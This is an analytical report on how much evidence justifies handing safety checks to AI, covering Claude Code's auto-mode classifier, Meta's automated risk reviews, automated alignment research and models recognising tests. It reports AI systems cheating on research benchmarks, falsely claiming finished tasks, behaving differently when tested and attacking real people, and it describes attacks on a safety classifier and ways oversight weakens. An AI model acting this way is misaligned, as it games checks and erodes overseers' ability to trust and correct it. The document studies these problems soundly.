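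In a more favorable result, crews handled an engine fire equally well after a rest period that ended early, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few pilots took part.

Rutten and colleagues repeatedly note that the manufacturers hadn't given details of the systems meant to support the pilot, so nobody could estimate how well they would work. The study therefore doesn't show that flying with one pilot awake is unsafe. In aviation, the missing information counted against the proposal. The city officials whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed often didn't get such details from sellers either, but some of their cities bought the product anyway. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend flying large airliners with a single pilot.

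### Two engineering cultures

A typical AI developer trains a model, measures its average performance on test cases, releases it and fixes the problems users report. This works well for an app that sorts holiday photos. Safety engineers, such as those who work on aircraft, instead start by listing what could go wrong and expect the maker to show that each hazard is under control before anyone uses the product.

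*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describes how people in lower-risk fields commonly accept a demonstration or a testimonial as sufficient evidence and trust a system until it fails. The committee considers this generally incompatible with safety-critical engineering. It wants manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after an accident. It also suggests review boards, like those that approve research on human subjects, to examine deployment plans before anyone is exposed to a system.

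The committee's point about human backup is particularly relevant to hospitals, where software that reads medical images usually advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. In many safety-critical fields, engineers have to show that the system is safe without relying on a person to step in.

Safety engineers can't rely on their usual methods alone for AI, because they check software against a written specification, and nobody can write down exactly what makes a shape on a scan look like a knife. AI developers have much more experience of measuring performance on huge numbers of varied cases. A weapons scanner needs both a list of the ways someone could get a knife through and enough tests of each to calculate a miss rate.

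### Whether strict rules cost lives

Strict rules can keep out AI systems that are better than the people now doing the job, and people may die before those systems are approved. This objection is serious, and its strength depends mainly on how quickly someone would notice a bad system.

Suppose a new sepsis alarm has an 80% chance of working. If it works, it will prevent 100 deaths a year across a group of hospitals. If it doesn't, staff will rely on it anyway and 100 more patients will die each year. A year of testing would show whether it works. Waiting for the result would leave an average of 80 deaths unprevented (80% of 100). Launching at once would cause an average of 20 deaths (20% of 100) for every year that a bad alarm stays in use. The hospitals should launch now if they would discover a failure within four years, and test first if it would take them longer.

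Four years may not be enough time. Fenton and colleagues' study of the early mammography software came out nine years after US regulators approved the first product.

Hospitals have better options than those two, such as letting the alarm advise nurses who still make all their usual rounds. Patients would get some of the benefit during the test year, and a bad alarm would do much less harm, so a rule that forbids even this is too strict.

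The harm from delay also depends on how well the existing process works. Two-pilot airliners are already extremely safe, and Rutten and colleagues expected little economic gain from the change unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, so the public loses very little by waiting a few more years for research. If nobody opens security alerts, by contrast, a long approval process would leave them unchecked for longer.

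So far, there is limited evidence that these rules are holding AI back. Federal agencies reported 69% more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, though part of the increase came from better reporting. Brookings attributes slow adoption mainly to shortages of skilled staff, problems with purchasing and funding, low public trust and a culture of avoiding risk. Strict rules could make that culture more cautious. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI devices, and European lawmakers postponed their rules before most of them could cause delays.

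Under M-25-21, an agency can get a waiver if following the rules would make people less safe overall. FedScoop looked for waivers after the deadline and found hardly any. The one it described was for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy hadn't classed that tool as high-impact.

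## How AI companies hand their own safety checks to AI

AI companies largely decide for themselves how much evidence they need before handing one of their safety checks to AI. Unlike a town council buying a gunshot detector, they have the engineers, data and money to test almost anything. Yet their published evidence ranges from a study with more than a thousand people to almost nothing.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

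Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software by running commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete a company's data or publish its private code, so the agent originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. The company says that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

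In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model) decides in the user's place whether to allow the agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes through a quick filter that tends to block, and the classifier then takes a slower look at whatever the filter blocked. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. The classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't sway it.

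Anthropic tested the filter alone and then the full check.

| March 2026 test | Cases | Quick filter alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' real work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real dangerous actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower look removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The full check missed 9 of the 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be roughly 9 to 30%. It could also be higher than the test suggests, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing from the test.

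Anthropic said auto mode was a big improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every request carefully. It also said auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In April, independent researchers stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed dangerous actions far more often than Anthropic's figure suggested.

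### The human baseline

The March article had no figure for how many dangerous commands users catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supplied one that August. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never have run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

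| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The table also shows that a second check by these testers would have added little. They stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

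The classifier may not have improved much since March. Its new miss rate of 11% is within the earlier test's range of 9 to 30%, and the two tests used different commands. The main difference was that Anthropic now knew how badly the existing check worked.

Several features of the study probably make auto mode look better than it is. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a database would have done them no harm, and a developer connected to her own company's database would probably read more carefully. But even if developers doing real work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%.

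The commands were also clearly dangerous. Real mistakes by coding agents often look like sensible steps towards what the user asked for. The user has an advantage in spotting these because she knows what she meant by "clean up old branches", while the classifier has to infer it. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If there were only 20, the test was closer to 20 independent trials than to 1,053.

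Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents work for longer. But it published the raw counts, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. Few of the sellers in the earlier cases did that.

Anthropic also reports that users had come to approve 97% of requests, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. On its own this is weak evidence, because most requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. This suggests that asking fewer and better questions might also reduce approval fatigue. The study compared auto mode only with the existing requests, so nobody knows how a better-designed human check would have done.

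### Users who had already switched the check off

Many users had stopped reviewing commands long before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, 62% had bypassed the approval system at some point or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off. If people catch none of the dangerous commands in those sessions and 13.6% in the rest, they catch about 10% overall.

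For those users, auto mode restores a check that they had removed. It also suspends any user-written rule broad enough to let almost any command through. This is a good reason to give auto mode to people who would otherwise have no check, but not for a bank to drop its senior engineer's review of changes to the payments system, because Anthropic didn't compare auto mode with that kind of review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

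The company's other evidence is mixed. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of the successful attacks, and Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

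Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Those attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so the result is closer to 72 independent tests than to 720, and the true success rate for new scenarios could still be about 4%. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra protection. If that figure covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about the classifier, though it is good evidence about the models.

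Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans from 14 August, and sensibly left it optional for large companies so that their administrators had time to review it. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans, but the published data cover only Claude Code. Anthropic says that it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. However, an assistant that can send email makes different mistakes from one that edits code, and nobody can take back a message sent to the wrong client. The company could also test auto mode in those apps by planting dangerous actions and comparing its performance with that of ordinary office workers.

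### Meta's risk reviews

For years, teams of people at Meta checked whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread falsehoods before the features launched. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*).

Under the plan, the team that builds a feature fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, only when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

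Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that the company was considering automation for sensitive areas, including the safety of its AI and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, who used to work on public policy at Facebook, said that automated systems could cut duplicated work but that people needed to check them. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

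Automating 90% of reviews could be reasonable if 90% of changes are minor. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the people who answer it want to launch. If a team doesn't realise that a new sharing button will expose teenagers' locations, its answers will describe a harmless button, and an AI that assesses those answers correctly will still approve it. A random audit would catch this only if the auditors examined the feature as well as the questionnaire.

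The audits may be Meta's best evidence, but Allyn and Bond report neither their results nor how often the human reviewers used to miss a serious risk. Outsiders can identify and debate the faults in Anthropic's evidence for auto mode, but Meta gave them nothing to examine. In October 2025, according to Business Insider, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for them. The employees who lost those jobs were also the fallback if the automation failed.

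### Models that work on their own tests

Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it, and they increasingly use AI to build and repair the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the tools used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such work to influence its own results.

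Nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 did so, but honest work can also bias a test. Engineers tend to look for bugs when a result seems wrong. If a bug makes a harmless model fail a safety test, somebody will probably ask the model to fix it, but a bug that lets a dangerous model pass may go unnoticed. A developer can reduce the risk by having a different model do the repairs, and by checking that the finished tests catch a model it has trained to misbehave.

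*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines the wider problem of AI agents writing code inside the companies that develop them. The four researchers, from the University of Oxford, the non-profit SaferAI and independent practice, used hazard analysis methods employed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including one developed by Leveson. They applied these methods to an imaginary developer, pieced together from public documents, and described four ways its safeguards could weaken without any of them breaking.

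| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Drift | Exceptions pile up, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows |
| Model swap | A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one |
| Saturation | Code and tests written by the agent become the standard for judging its next work |
| Anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and confirms the explanation instead of judging the code independently |

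Each decision behind the drift can seem sensible. For example, removing an alert that never sounds saves time, even though an alert for a rare disaster is supposed to stay silent for years. Opus 4.6's work on its own tests is a direct form of saturation. Auto mode avoids anchored review by withholding the agent's explanation from its classifier, whereas a programmer reviewing an agent's code usually sees that explanation.

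Monitoring can also catch problems too late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses an AI model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, roughly 30 minutes after the fact. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week, after automated layers filter out the rest. OpenAI's half-hour delay leaves time to stop a bad change that nobody has put into use yet, but not to stop a leak.

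Carlucci and colleagues also searched the public documents for the people responsible. They found a named role that can widen a model's use before an audit is complete, but none that can narrow it again, and nobody named as having the power to pause a model. The companies may well have given people these powers without saying so publicly. If they haven't, a fault could continue as Robodebt did, with nobody responsible for stopping it.

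The analysis is a list of things to check, not evidence that any company has these problems, because the researchers had no access to real operations. They used AI models to suggest some of the scenarios and then reviewed the suggestions by hand. Their analysis of gradual weakening assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, which might not hold for a misbehaving agent. They recommend that companies give an auditor confidential figures, such as the delay between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. Any organisation with an AI agent could collect these figures for itself.

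### Handing over alignment research

Alignment research is work to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It is safety-critical because companies will rely on it to decide whether more powerful models are safe to release. Some of these companies hope to have AI do much of the research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early trial of this. The trial was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The score is the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's potential accuracy that the training recovers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of them and scores 0.75.

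Two human researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000.

The methods worked less well outside the original task. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the second-best made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the AIs doing the research had also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

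A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception, flattery and complying with harmful requests. The methods reduced all ten, and did so again on a test Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults that people worked on. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. Anthropic's own summary is easier to misread because it compares the 85% of the gap that Claude closed on deception with the 20% that people closed,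 which is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The experiment closest to a real handover used a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is remarkable for 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on that same kind of audit, which covers only ten faults. The early version could have had another fault that neither Sonnet 5 nor the audit looked for.

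### The argument against

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results don't justify handing the whole job to AI. Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote it. The paper sets aside the possibility that the AI systems doing the research would sabotage the work, and argues that even well-meaning ones could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next model is safe.

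The argument starts from the premise that before a company releases a powerful model, research must estimate the chance that the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The estimate has to be both accurate and reassuring. Neither of Anthropic's studies attempted such an estimate, and they instead raised scores on problems that people had already defined.

Producing the estimate requires judgements that people make badly and can't easily check. A company can't put a model in charge of a power grid to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge what the results show about the real risk. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that they chose faults that require little of this judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of their paper, says that "an objective benchmark,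 not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The version with "Well-characterized" in its title drops the word "objective" and says that benchmarks chosen in advance decide. The second wording is better, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks. Their choice matters, because the improvement didn't carry over to other tests when the automated researchers worked on only one benchmark.

Someone also has to add up the evidence from separate studies, and ten studies can all miss a scheming model for the same reason. If all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the chance that they all miss the scheming model is at least about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share their training and their blind spots. Anthropic's results support them. In the April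 study, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas unless each got a different starting point, and in August, 98% of the proposed fixes for flattery used the same basic technique.

The most disputed premise is that AI's errors will be harder to catch than people's. Training rewards a model for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those the judges overlook. Some will be mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for current models: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

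Anthropic replies that it can catch this. A monitor examined 1,601 research attempts in the August study and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Most of these reran the same method to get a luckier score, and none became a reported result. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the 2.4% excludes any cheating it missed. Chen and colleagues could plant disguised cheating among the attempts and measure how much the monitor misses. They warn that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

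Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains errors. It is plausible that AI errors are harder to find, but nobody has measured this against a human baseline. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

In most sciences, a mistake that reviewers miss comes to light later, when an experiment or a structure fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in alignment research may not be caught in time, because they could lead a company to release a dangerous model. This concern is weaker today because, as they accept, bad behaviour in current models is often easy to spot, so companies can still learn from failures. The concern grows as models become more capable, which is also when companies most want to hand this research to AI.

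The last premise is that nobody yet knows how to train AI to make these judgements well. People can't reward good answers they can't recognise. Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could solve this by teaching models to assess vaguer kinds of work, but the best method so far made no clear difference to a production model.

Together, the studies support letting AI run large numbers of experiments while people choose the measures and keep some tests hidden, but they don't support letting AI decide that the next model is safe. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

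Waiting to use AI for safety research also has a downside. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful models while people do all the safety research by hand, that research will fall behind. This is a reason to use AI for safety experiments now, and perhaps also to slow the development of those models.

### Tests that the model recognises

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The tests accurately measured the cars' emissions in the laboratory, but not on the road. AI safety tests can go wrong in the same way, even if nobody planned it, if the model can detect that it is being tested.

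A model that detects such a test may change its behaviour, so the result may not describe ordinary use. A seller's demonstration has a similar problem, because the seller chooses conditions that suit the product. Running more of the same tests won't help. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 299 clean results don't show that its failure rate in ordinary use is at most 1%.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI are weakening. The underlying research paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's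 *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently when it considers that it might be in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

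In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test can therefore look either better or worse than it is, and a developer can't correct for the error without knowing its direction.

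According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers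 treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed that nothing was real. A developer who dismisses such behaviour because the model "knew it was a test" is assuming that the model can always distinguish tests from real life.

A model's ability to tell a test from real use matters particularly in automated alignment research, where the AI doing the work may know a lot about what such tests look like. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a research assistant's job inside an AI company to see whether four models would sabotage safety research. They also examined how well the models could tell the simulation from real use. A finding of no sabotage is hard to interpret without that second measurement.

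Developers can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues that it is being tested. They can also run each test with and without telling the model it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. The most direct solution is to measure behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use. Anthropic's sample of 52 dangerous actions in Claude Code was too small to give a precise miss rate, but the actions came from employees' real work, so the agent had no test to recognise.
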